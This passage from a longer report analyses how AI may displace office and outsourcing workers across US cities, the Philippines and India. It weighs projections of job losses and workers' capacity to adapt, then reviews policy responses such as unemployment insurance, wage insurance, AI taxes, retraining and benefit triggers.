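AI exposure varies little between metropolitan areas in the United States. San Jose's exposure is 1.4 times that of Las Vegas, whereas watchmaking's share of jobs in Courtelary was almost twenty times the Swiss average. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-advertising site, scored 386 metropolitan areas by the share of skills in a typical job advertisement that AI could transform. The scores range from about 40% to 60%, with an average of 44%. They are similar partly because the method gives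 each sector the same score everywhere, ignoring the difference between, say, an insurer's head office and its local branches.

A city can also look more diversified than it is. One with banks, law firms, software companies and a university could score low on the Krugman index, which measures specialization by industry, even though the same AI model could do some of the work in all four.

Exposure is still mostly potential. Brookings later mapped observed exposure, which reflects how people already use AI, and found that it was only 13% to 17% even in highly exposed states such as Massachusetts, New York and California.

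### Projected job losses by city and occupation

*Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, published in March 2026 by Digital Planet, a research centre at Tufts University, projects job losses, not just exposure. It estimates that 9.3 million of 151 million American jobs, or about 6%, are at risk over the next two to five years. The estimate ranges from 2.7 million to 19.5 million, depending on how quickly employers adopt AI.

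The Tufts researchers used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to estimate how far AI had already automated each kind of task. They assumed that automation of all tasks would then advance the same distance along an S-shaped curve, and calculated how much work would be left in each occupation and how much expertise it would need. Less work means less demand for workers, and the more expertise the remaining work needs, the fewer people are qualified to do it. To project future employment, the researchers applied David Autor and Neil Thompson's estimates of how such changes affected employment in recent decades. They then reduced the projected losses in physical jobs and set the losses for legislators to zero.

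The projection therefore depends on employers responding to AI much as they did to earlier computers. It also leaves out new jobs because the researchers thought there was too little evidence about them. The 9.3 million is thus an estimate of jobs lost, and the change in total employment could be very different. A similar index in 1920 would have counted the telephone operators AT&T was about to replace but none of the secretarial jobs that other employers later created.

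Earlier automation mostly helped the cities that now have the highest projected rates of job loss. San Jose has the highest rate of any large metropolitan area, and the District of Columbia, at 11.3%, has a higher rate than any state. Durham, Boulder, Ithaca, Madison and Ann Arbor, all university towns, are among the 25 most vulnerable cities. New York would lose the most jobs, over 600,000, but it has about 9 million.

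Losses differ much more between occupations than between places. Digital Planet projects that writers would lose 57% of their jobs and computer programmers 55%, and that 26 occupations would account for half of all losses. Over five years, a 57% loss is about 16% a year, not far below the rate in British coal after the strike. The whole economy would lose little more than 1% of its jobs a year, which attrition could easily cover if the losses were evenly spread.

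Projected losses in 33 occupations, which employ about 4.9 million people, range from under 10% to over 40% depending on the speed of adoption. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) has a similar weakness. Its model of 236 occupations places 71% of them above its threshold for moderate risk in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2027, but none in Seattle or New York. The only difference between the cities is the assumed speed of adoption. The model predicts moderate risk across many information-processing jobs, but no collapse in any one of them.

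### Who could cope with losing a job

A software developer and a secretary may be equally exposed to AI but have very different prospects if they lose their jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) measures this difference for 356 occupations covering 96% of American workers. Its index of adaptive capacity has four parts: typical savings minus unsecured debts, the share of workers aged 55 or over, the density of jobs where workers live, and how well their skills transfer to other occupations.

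The score for transferable skills in occupation *i* is

$$T_i=\frac{\sum_j e_j\,s_{ij}\,(1+g_j)}{\sum_j e_j\,(1+g_j)}$$

Here $e_j$ is the number of jobs in another occupation *j*, $s_{ij}$ measures how similar its skills are to those of occupation *i*, and $g_j$ is its officially projected growth from 2024 to 2034. A high score means a worker's skills resemble those used in many other jobs, especially growing ones.

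Manning and Aguirre convert each of the four parts into standard deviations above or below the average, counting a high share of older workers as a disadvantage. They weight the parts equally and rank occupations from 0 to 100 by the result. A score of 75 means an occupation's typical worker is better placed than 75% of American workers.

Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity and 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for capacity. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, those numbers would be about 18.5 million and 9.3 million.

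| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity (0–100) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |

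The three clerical occupations at the top of the table make up more than four-fifths of the 6.1 million. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that 86% of the 6.1 million are women. Moving the cutoff from 25 to 30 would add about 1.3 million people, most of them receptionists.

Exposed workers score well mainly because they have savings and live in cities. The correlation with exposure is 0.59 for savings and 0.43 for job density, but only 0.23 for transferable skills. Savings let people look for work longer, but there is only weak evidence that they then find better-paid jobs.

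The 6.1 million workers live almost everywhere, making up between 2.4% and 6.9% of workers in each of the 927 metropolitan and smaller urban areas in the study. In nine out of ten areas, the share is between 3.1% and 5.2%. It is highest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, because universities and state governments employ many clerks. The share is only 2.9% in San Jose, which has the highest projected job losses of any large city in the Tufts index. Workers there may be more likely to lose their jobs but should find it easier to recover.

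Even 6.9% is far below a pit village's dependence on coal, but it is enough to do damage. If the worst-placed town lost a third of these jobs, and 70% of its working-age residents had been employed, the loss would equal about 1.6% of all its working-age residents. The comparable loss of manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports by 2018 was 1.4% in American areas with well-above-average exposure. Because other towns have similar shares of these jobs, a displaced clerk would gain little by moving.

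### Outsourcing cities in the Philippines and India

The nearest thing to a coal town in cognitive work may be a city that answers telephones for foreign companies. The Philippines has about 1.9 million outsourcing workers, 1.68 million of them in contact centres and related office services. They hold roughly 4% of the country's jobs, but the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, puts the industry at more than 8% of GDP. The industry association's own figures, in IBPAP's *Industry Overview* (2026), show slower growth but no decline:

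| Year | Workers (millions) | Growth in workers | Revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.57 | 8% | 32.5 |
| 2023 | 1.70 | 8% | 35.5 |
| 2024 | 1.82 | 7% | 38.0 |
| 2025 | 1.89 | 4% | 40.3 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 1.94 | 3% | 42.3 |

In July 2026 the association cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The lower figure is slightly below 2025 employment. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) attributes the slowdown largely to automation and to clients paying for results instead of hours. But revenue per worker rose by only about 3% between 2022 and 2025, so AI has not yet made workers much more productive, unless companies have passed the savings on to clients through lower prices.

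The economist J.C. Punongbayan, writing in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), thinks the old target was too ambitious, since it would have required growth of 9.6% a year. American politicians have also proposed measures to return call-centre work to the United States, which could discourage clients from expanding in the Philippines regardless of what AI can do. Growth in total employment can also hide losses, because companies may cut some jobs while adding others.

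About a third of the Philippines' outsourcing jobs are outside Metro Manila. The trade site Outsource Accelerator puts Cebu's outsourcing workforce at 160,000, perhaps a tenth of all jobs in a metropolitan area of some three million people. Its article *AI threatens Philippines' BPO sector, Davao bucks trend* reports that Davao's had grown by 12% to nearly 85,000. The highest reported share is for Bacolod, a smaller city. Outsource Accelerator's *BPO sector accounts for 40% of total employment in Bacolod City* takes its figure from a recruitment site that counted only the city's ten largest industries, so the share of all employment must be lower than the title claims. These cities depend on outsourcing much less than Courtelary did on watches, though more than most American cities depend on any one office industry.

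Some local jobs have already been lost. Nearshore Americas' *The Big AI Pivot* reports that a Bacolod contact centre dismissed more than 120 workers in late 2024, days after it introduced AI. Philippine employers can also put staff on "floating status", without work, for up to six months. Ammachchi describes allegations that the American company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 people in Cebu, Iloilo and elsewhere. Former employees said that TTEC had lost a contract with Verizon, so AI may not have been a cause.

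Evidence from India conflicts. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) reports that the five largest IT companies increased their combined workforce by roughly 1% between April and September 2026. But Mathrubhumi (2026), a newspaper in Kerala, cites data from the staffing company Xpheno showing that headcount at major IT firms fell by 3% in 2026. The two counts may cover different companies, months or kinds of staff. The pressure on prices is clearer. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026) reports that clients are demanding steep price cuts because of AI. Handloom weavers' pay also fell long before their numbers did.

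Large layoffs would also hurt other local businesses. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) describes a restaurant near Manila where nearly all the customers are back-office workers, and reports that IT and outsourcing staff buy a major share of homes in Bengaluru. Newswav's *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO* cites International Monetary Fund research that found outsourcing has the highest share of Philippine jobs at risk from AI, but also that firms adopting automation had tended to hire more people.

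### Specialised towns in rich countries

Few towns in rich countries depend heavily on one kind of cognitive work. Indeed Hiring Lab lists Lexington Park, Maryland, and Huntsville, Alabama, as the most exposed small places, each with an exposure score of about 50%. Lexington Park has a naval air station that tests new technology, and Huntsville is a centre of aerospace research. Both depend on military and space budgets, so engineers there may be more likely to lose their jobs to federal budget cuts than to AI.

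Insurance towns are probably closer to the pattern of past industrial collapses. State Farm employs roughly one worker in eight in Bloomington–Normal, Illinois, many of them in office jobs handling claims and policies. If the company needed far fewer people, those who lost their jobs would have trouble finding similar work nearby. But unlike a typical mining village, the area also has a university and a large car factory.

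### Why this time might be easier

Most exposed workers live in cities where many employers could hire them. Manning and Aguirre cite Enrico Moretti and Moises Yi, who found that people displaced by company closures return to work more easily in larger labour markets, especially graduates and specialists. A programmer dismissed by a bank in Chicago can apply to hospitals, retailers and the city government. Unlike miners or watchmakers, many office workers can also take remote jobs in other cities without moving.

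A financial analyst with enough savings to live for a year without a salary can turn down a bad job, as redundancy payments allowed laid-off workers to do.

Education is a less certain advantage. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which displaced graduates' wages fell by 20% and those of high-school dropouts by only 3%, probably because graduates lost the value of what they had learned at their old firm. But Swedish research found smaller losses for the more educated.

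### Why it might be harder

All these advantages depend on other employers still wanting the same kinds of worker. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators often became typists because offices were hiring. A secretary displaced by AI might look for work as a receptionist, a payroll clerk or a customer-service agent, but AI can do much of that work too. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review, notes that most exposure scores measure one job at a time and don't account for whether the jobs a worker could move into are also at risk.

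Suppose a city has 1,000 displaced secretaries and 2,000 suitable vacancies a year, 1,400 of them in other exposed office occupations. If only secretaries lose their jobs, there are two vacancies for each of them. If employers also halve their hiring in those other occupations and lay off 1,500 people there, who apply for the same jobs, 2,500 people compete for 1,300 vacancies, or about one for every two people.

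The index of adaptive capacity would barely reflect this change. If projected growth fell from zero to −30% in every occupation, each term $(1+g_j)$ would become 0.7, the 0.7s would cancel, and every score for transferable skills would stay the same. The formula measures how similar other jobs are and which are growing relative to the rest, but it doesn't measure the number of vacancies. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that their index is most useful when displacement is isolated, and that the supply of jobs may matter more than personal characteristics when related occupations shrink together.

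Web designers, for example, have the highest possible score for adaptive capacity, but Digital Planet projects that they would lose 55% of their jobs, the same share as programmers, whose work many of them might otherwise take up. Workers who move into a less exposed occupation could also push down pay there. Manning and Aguirre give the example of clerical workers crowding into child care, which AI itself hardly threatens.

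The loss of high salaries would also hurt people who do no office work. Manning and Aguirre cite Danish research showing that when someone loses a job, their household cuts spending by 30% of the lost income. At that rate, a displaced developer whose income fell by $120,000 would spend $36,000 less a year, including money that had gone to local cooks, cleaners and builders. Americans might cut back more, because Denmark's unemployment benefits are generous. But many of the people who profit from AI live in San Jose, San Francisco and New York, where their spending would replace some of what was lost, while far fewer live in Cebu and Springfield.

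For now, professionals in large cities could probably change jobs fairly easily, because employers there have not cut most exposed occupations at the same time. Clerical workers may already find it harder, because they have little saved and their alternatives are mostly other clerical jobs.

### What evidence would settle it

Researchers could compare displaced workers with similar savings in two cities of equal size, one where occupations related to theirs are growing and one where they are shrinking. If a decline in related occupations makes it harder to move, workers in the second city should take much longer to find work and accept lower pay. The comparison needs records that follow people from one employer to the next, like those used to study American factory workers after 2000. Payroll data from a fixed group of firms cannot show what happens to workers who leave those firms.

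Job advertisements give an earlier but weaker signal. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that they are somewhat less plentiful in highly exposed American cities than elsewhere, as the harder case predicts. But many of those cities also have large technology companies that overhired during the pandemic, which could also explain the difference. If restaurant and shop employment fell after office layoffs in exposed cities but not in others, that would be better evidence that lost salaries were hurting local services.

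Cebu and Bacolod may provide the clearest test of what happens when AI displaces people in a city that specialises in one kind of office work. Researchers would need regular employment figures for each city and a way to separate contracts lost to AI from those lost to American restrictions on offshoring. They would also need to count workers on floating status, who may stay in a company's headcount for months after their work has gone.

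## Policies proposed for AI displacement

Proposals from politicians, economists and AI companies for dealing with AI displacement multiplied in 2026, especially in the United States. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts them into four kinds. Brakes slow the replacement of workers to gain time, without necessarily discouraging other uses of AI. Steers influence what employers and workers choose, for instance by making it relatively cheaper to keep staff or by drawing students into nursing. Buffers, such as benefits and retraining, limit the harm to people who lose their jobs. Shifts are deeper changes, such as a shorter working week or wider ownership of the wealth AI creates.

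### Unemployment insurance

The simplest policy is to improve unemployment insurance, which already pays workers whatever the cause of their layoff. Each American state sets its own terms, and some offer very little. According to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12. Florida and Arizona replace less than 15% of the average weekly wage. Almost three-quarters of potentially eligible people did not apply, according to official figures from 2022, partly because the rules are confusing.

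The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, published in October 2026, recommends larger unemployment benefits that last longer, with more uniform eligibility rules. Third Way, a centrist think tank, wants the federal government to guarantee a minimum benefit in every state. Edwards (2026) would also enrol people in Medicaid, the public health insurance for the poor, when they apply for unemployment benefits. Otherwise, people who stay on their old employer's health plan may have to pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own.

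The best argument for building on this system is that workers waited a long time for Trade Adjustment Assistance while officials investigated their claims. The Economic Policy Institute warns that a separate programme for AI would face similar trouble over eligibility and would also depend on Congress to renew it.

Unemployment insurance is short-term help for what may be a long-term loss. A worker who earned $50,000 and received half of it for 26 weeks would get $12,500. By Davis and von Wachter's estimates, the same worker would lose $70,000 to $140,000 over twenty years. The system also generally excludes freelancers and people looking for a first job. So far, there is more evidence that AI has harmed these groups than any others, and higher benefits would not help them unless states also changed who can claim.

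Reformers disagree about what employers should pay toward unemployment insurance. Employers' contributions rise when they lay people off, but only up to a limit. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* argues that firms with many layoffs therefore don't bear the full cost, and proposes a separate AI displacement insurance. Raising the limit would make layoffs more expensive but also give employers more reason to contest former employees' claims. The Economic Policy Institute wants a system in which employers gain nothing from keeping workers off benefits.

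### Wage insurance and transition insurance

Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published in October 2026, sets out a scheme related to wage insurance and estimates its cost. In the mid-2000s Litan, an economist, had helped write a Brookings plan for workers displaced by technology or offshoring. That plan would have replaced half of a worker's lost earnings for two years, up to $10,000 a year, at an expected cost of $3.5 billion a year, or $25 for each American worker.

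AI could make such a scheme much more expensive. Suppose it displaced 9.3 million people over five years, the middle projection from Digital Planet, and each soon found a job paying $15,000 less. Replacing half the difference for two years would cost about $28 billion a year once the scheme was fully running, or about $185 a year for every worker, displaced or not. The government would recover some of that in taxes. The old cap would leave professionals with little protection. A developer whose pay fell from $120,000 to $70,000 would get back only a fifth of the loss.

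Wage insurance has support from AI companies as well as think tanks. Anthropic published an economic policy framework in June 2026 with scenarios ranging from modest growth to one in which output doubles and wages collapse. According to *Economic Stabilizers*, an article in the newsletter The Job, the measures for the framework's milder scenario include wage insurance, training grants and looser occupational licensing.

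The wage insurance scheme for older American workers displaced by trade is a strong precedent, since it got them back to work sooner and more than paid for itself. But workers receive wage insurance only if they find a new job. If AI cut jobs in many clerical occupations at once, displaced clerks might not find even the worse-paid jobs that wage insurance is meant to make acceptable.

### Benefits run by unions

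*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes letting unions and similar organisations run unemployment funds alongside those of the states. Workers could choose a union's fund, which would pay their benefits, help them look for work and arrange retraining. Employers and workers would finance the fund through payroll contributions, the federal government would add subsidies, and the state would transfer enough money to cover the benefits of anyone who chose it. Unions in Sweden, Denmark and Finland already run similar funds.

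Hertel-Fernandez hopes the funds would also rebuild union membership, which has fallen from about a third of American workers in the 1950s to a tenth. In polling for the organisation that published the plan, at least half of voters supported it after hearing arguments for and against.

The typesetters' history supports only part of the case for a union fund. Their union won job guarantees in New York while newspapers could not publish without its members, but union membership did not save the strikers' jobs at Wapping. A union fund might serve displaced workers better than a state office does, and it could recruit members in trades that now have no union. It would not by itself give those workers the power to stop production.

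### Brakes: bans, notice and reporting

Most of the brakes that have become law protect customers as much as workers. In 2025 Illinois prohibited the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. A California law of 2024 requires human judgement in some sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer should cover a treatment, and a politically varied group of states has followed. Most other proposals remained bills when Brookings reviewed them in June 2026:

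| Measure | Where | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on AI replacing certain teachers and therapists | Illinois | Law |
| Copies of the Illinois bans | Florida, New York, Pennsylvania | Bills |
| Human judgement in sensitive decisions | California and several other states | Law |
| Disclosure of AI-related layoffs | Congress and several states | Bills |
| Assessment of effects on workers before automating | Several states | Bills |
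| Taxes or loss of subsidies for firms that replace workers | New York | Bills |
| Right to retraining | New Jersey | Bills |
| Right to retraining | Congress | Introduced before the pandemic, not advancing |

A ban on replacing workers with AI works best when customers cannot easily get the work done elsewhere. When the law protected silk weavers' wages in Spitalfields, much of the work moved away. A college that must teach students in Illinois cannot move its work as easily as a publisher, who can get a translation just as good from a translator or chatbot in another country.

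Rules requiring advance notice of layoffs suit factories better than offices. A 1988 federal law requires larger American employers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff, but it generally applies only when at least 50 people lose their jobs at one site. It would not usually require notice from an insurer that dismissed ten claims clerks in each of twenty offices, or from a firm that only stopped hiring.

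German miners had eleven years' notice because one company ran all the remaining pits and knew when they would close. A firm that buys an AI system may not know how many people it will need in two years, so a law can require notice only of layoffs that managers have already planned.

Reporting rules aim only to find out how AI is affecting jobs. Since 2025 New York State has asked employers filing layoff notices whether automation contributed. In roughly the first year, companies almost never said it had. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a broader proposal, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs every quarter, along with hiring, retraining and posts left empty because of AI. The count of empty posts matters most at present, because AI seems to be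 reducing hiring more than causing layoffs.

Under a reporting law, employers would still have to decide which job losses count as AI-related. Similar judgments about cause made trade petitions slow and inconsistent. Errors do less harm in a statistical report than in a decision about a worker's benefits, so a reporting law is easier to defend if no payment depends on how employers classify job losses.

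### Taxing AI and bargaining over it

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants a tax on AI providers, with a higher rate on AI that big corporations use. He argues that the present system rewards automation because it taxes wages but not AI. An employer who replaces someone earning $60,000 saves about $4,600 in payroll taxes as well as the salary. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, also want to tax labour and capital more evenly. More broadly, they want to use taxes, public purchasing and public investment to favour technologies that make workers' skills and expertise more valuable.

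PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets* reports that OpenAI fears AI will shrink the payroll taxes that pay for social programmes, and thinks new taxes could fill the gap without slowing adoption. Brookings says OpenAI's paper does not endorse specific proposals. Casar, by contrast, hopes a tax will save jobs, which it can do only if it makes some firms use less AI. At a given tax rate, the more firms the tax deters, the less money it raises, so Congress would have to decide which aim matters more.

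*Future tax policy*, an article from Brookings, argues that some tax reforms make sense as AI begins to displace workers, while others would do more harm than good until AI is far more autonomous. In models that support taxing automation, the best rates are mostly low and temporary, and such rates would not have saved the handloom weavers' livelihoods.

Workers could also bargain directly over how employers use AI. The Economic Policy Institute (2026) is not very alarmed about AI and considers more bargaining power the best AI policy for workers. *A people-first vision for the future of work* (Friedler, Booth and colleagues, 2026) favours institutions in which government, employers and workers jointly design how AI is used. German law goes some way towards this. Since 2021, works councils, which employees elect, have had a right to outside expertise when they assess an employer's plans for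 AI.

American screenwriters won limits on AI in 2023 after a long strike. They could stop production, as New York's typesetters could before 1974, and the studios had no good substitute for them. Few customer-service agents or secretaries have that bargaining power. Just under 6% of American private-sector workers belong to unions, and Brookings finds that people in the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to belong to one. The Wapping dispute suggests that workers should bargain while employers still need them, and some office workers may not have long to do so.

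### Retraining without a single employer

Retraining has the widest political support. RAISE US, a nonprofit founded by Gina Raimondo, a Democratic former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor, has more than $500 million for new forms of education and training. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that RAISE US will begin in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. At the $13,623 per participant that training cost under Trade Adjustment Assistance, $500 million would train only about 37,000 people, compared with 6.1 million Americans in jobs with high exposure and low adaptive capacity.

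Brookings criticises American training as "train-and-pray" because courses often have little connection to vacancies. It favours apprenticeships and large-scale recruitment into nursing and the building trades, where employers are already short of staff. These measures would give displaced workers the practical help that handloom weavers seldom got. A separate Brookings article suggests tax credits for firms that retrain the workers they lay off, along with health benefits that workers keep between jobs.

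Sweden's miners and shipyard workers are the most encouraging precedent for intensive help. Each group had worked for one employer in one place, so officials knew whom to help and could start at once. Officials would find it much harder to reach thousands of clerks laid off a few at a time by hundreds of firms. A right to retraining, such as New Jersey's bills propose, could reach scattered workers, but only if they knew about it. Many workers eligible for trade assistance did not know about that program.

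### Does it still make sense to help places?

Place-based policy suits job losses from AI less well than it suited those from coal, because the most vulnerable clerical workers live in almost every American town. If a government chose areas by AI exposure, much of the money would go to San Jose, New York and other rich cities where displaced workers have many possible employers. Helping individuals directly would reach vulnerable clerks wherever they live.

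Brookings argues that regions will need support because AI's effects will be uneven, and that joblessness concentrated in one community does extra damage. Displaced workers also tend to stay where they are, as Americans did after 2000, so a local employer may help them more than a training voucher. Benjamin Austin, Edward Glaeser and Lawrence Summers argued in 2018 that employment subsidies do more good where many people are out of work, because more of the jobs go to people who would otherwise have none.

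These arguments support aid to places with persistently low employment, whatever the cause. A government using that test would not have to predict where AI will eliminate jobs or prove that AI caused the losses. It could help Bloomington–Normal if insurance layoffs left employment there persistently low, and would spend nothing on San Jose while displaced programmers there were finding work.

Past industrial collapses are also a reason to keep expectations low. Neither Limburg's new state jobs nor investment aid to the Swiss watch districts quickly replaced the lost jobs, although in both cases it was obvious where to send the money. Most American proposals would not help a more specialised city such as Cebu, even though American companies buy much of its work.

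### Shorter weeks and shares in AI

The most ambitious proposals would make people less dependent on wages. In its framework, Anthropic argues for a capital account for every American, which would give people assets before they lose income. OpenAI has described a public fund that would hold stakes in AI companies. Nobody would need to prove why they lost a job, but each person would receive little. A $10,000 account earning 5% would pay $500 a year, or 1% of a $50,000 salary. Such accounts could replace wages only if AI made the assets enormously more valuable.

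None of the earlier collapses tested shared ownership on this scale. They offer more evidence about shorter hours, which could spread the remaining work among more people. Neither the 35-hour week that New York's printers won nor short time in Lancashire's mills saved those trades. Recent trials of a four-day week had encouraging results, according to Brookings, but they mostly tested whether staff could do the same work in less time, not whether shorter hours help when there is less work to do.

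### Act now, or wait for the losses?

In July 2026 a group of economists published a letter urging governments to act before large job losses appear. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, which Equitable Growth published in November, likewise argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of job losses is no excuse for not helping workers today. Kornbluh and Rodney (2026) report in *Milken-Harris Poll* that 80% of Americans want AI workforce programmes now.

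Help came too late to do much for British miners or for Swiss watchmakers, many of whom lost their jobs before unemployment insurance became compulsory. But acting early is not enough, since Trade Adjustment Assistance was decades old when Chinese imports surged and still did not reach many workers.

Others want narrower measures or very few. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favours targeted policies that can adapt as evidence arrives, because AI's effects will be uneven. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* notes that the labour market has absorbed people displaced by earlier technologies, including industrial robots. It also cites the history of telephone operators, which only partly supports its case, because young women found other work but operators over 25 fared worse.

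Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that safety nets failed in the past and could idle millions of workers. The former miners on British incapacity benefit offer some support for this claim, but they had few jobs to look for, and American wage insurance had the opposite effect. Equitable Growth cites research on California from 2000 to 2020 that found unemployment benefits did little to discourage work. The design of the benefit seems to matter more than whether the government intervenes.

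Much of the disagreement is easier to settle one policy at a time. Better unemployment insurance would be useful even if AI displaced hardly anyone, so there is little reason to delay it. A tax on AI would be harder to justify in that case, because it would have slowed a useful technology when there was little job loss to prevent.

As a compromise, a government can pass a law now with a trigger, so that it takes effect only if conditions worsen. Third Way proposes that unemployment benefits expand automatically when layoffs surge. The United States already has such a programme, Extended Benefits, which adds 13 to 20 weeks of payments in states with high unemployment. It has worked so poorly that Congress has had to pass temporary extensions nine times.

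The main trigger for extra weeks of benefits is a state's insured unemployment rate, which counts only people receiving regular benefits. It must reach 5% and be at least 20% higher than in the same months of the previous two years. If 8% of a state's workers were unemployed but only a quarter of them received benefits, the insured rate would be about 2%, and the extra weeks would not start. In a long slump, the comparison with earlier years can also end the payments while unemployment is still high. States may adopt a broader trigger based on total unemployment, but many have not.

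AI could easily displace many workers without meeting either test. If a third of America's 1.7 million general secretaries lost their jobs at once, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points. Graduates who never found a first job would not appear in benefit claims. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* therefore recommends frequent data on how firms use AI, better tracking of workers who change jobs, and an adjustment programme that could grow quickly. A trigger based on falling employment in particular occupations or places would detect more of the harm than one based on national unemployment, but small samples would also cause more false alarms.

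Better data would not help if the money took years to arrive. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) suggests combining insurance for people displaced by AI with a small payment to everyone, which the government could raise if unemployment became widespread and lasting. The payment would do little at first, but officials would already know where to send larger sums. The community programme that Congress created in 1993 had no such arrangement in place and took years to begin paying.
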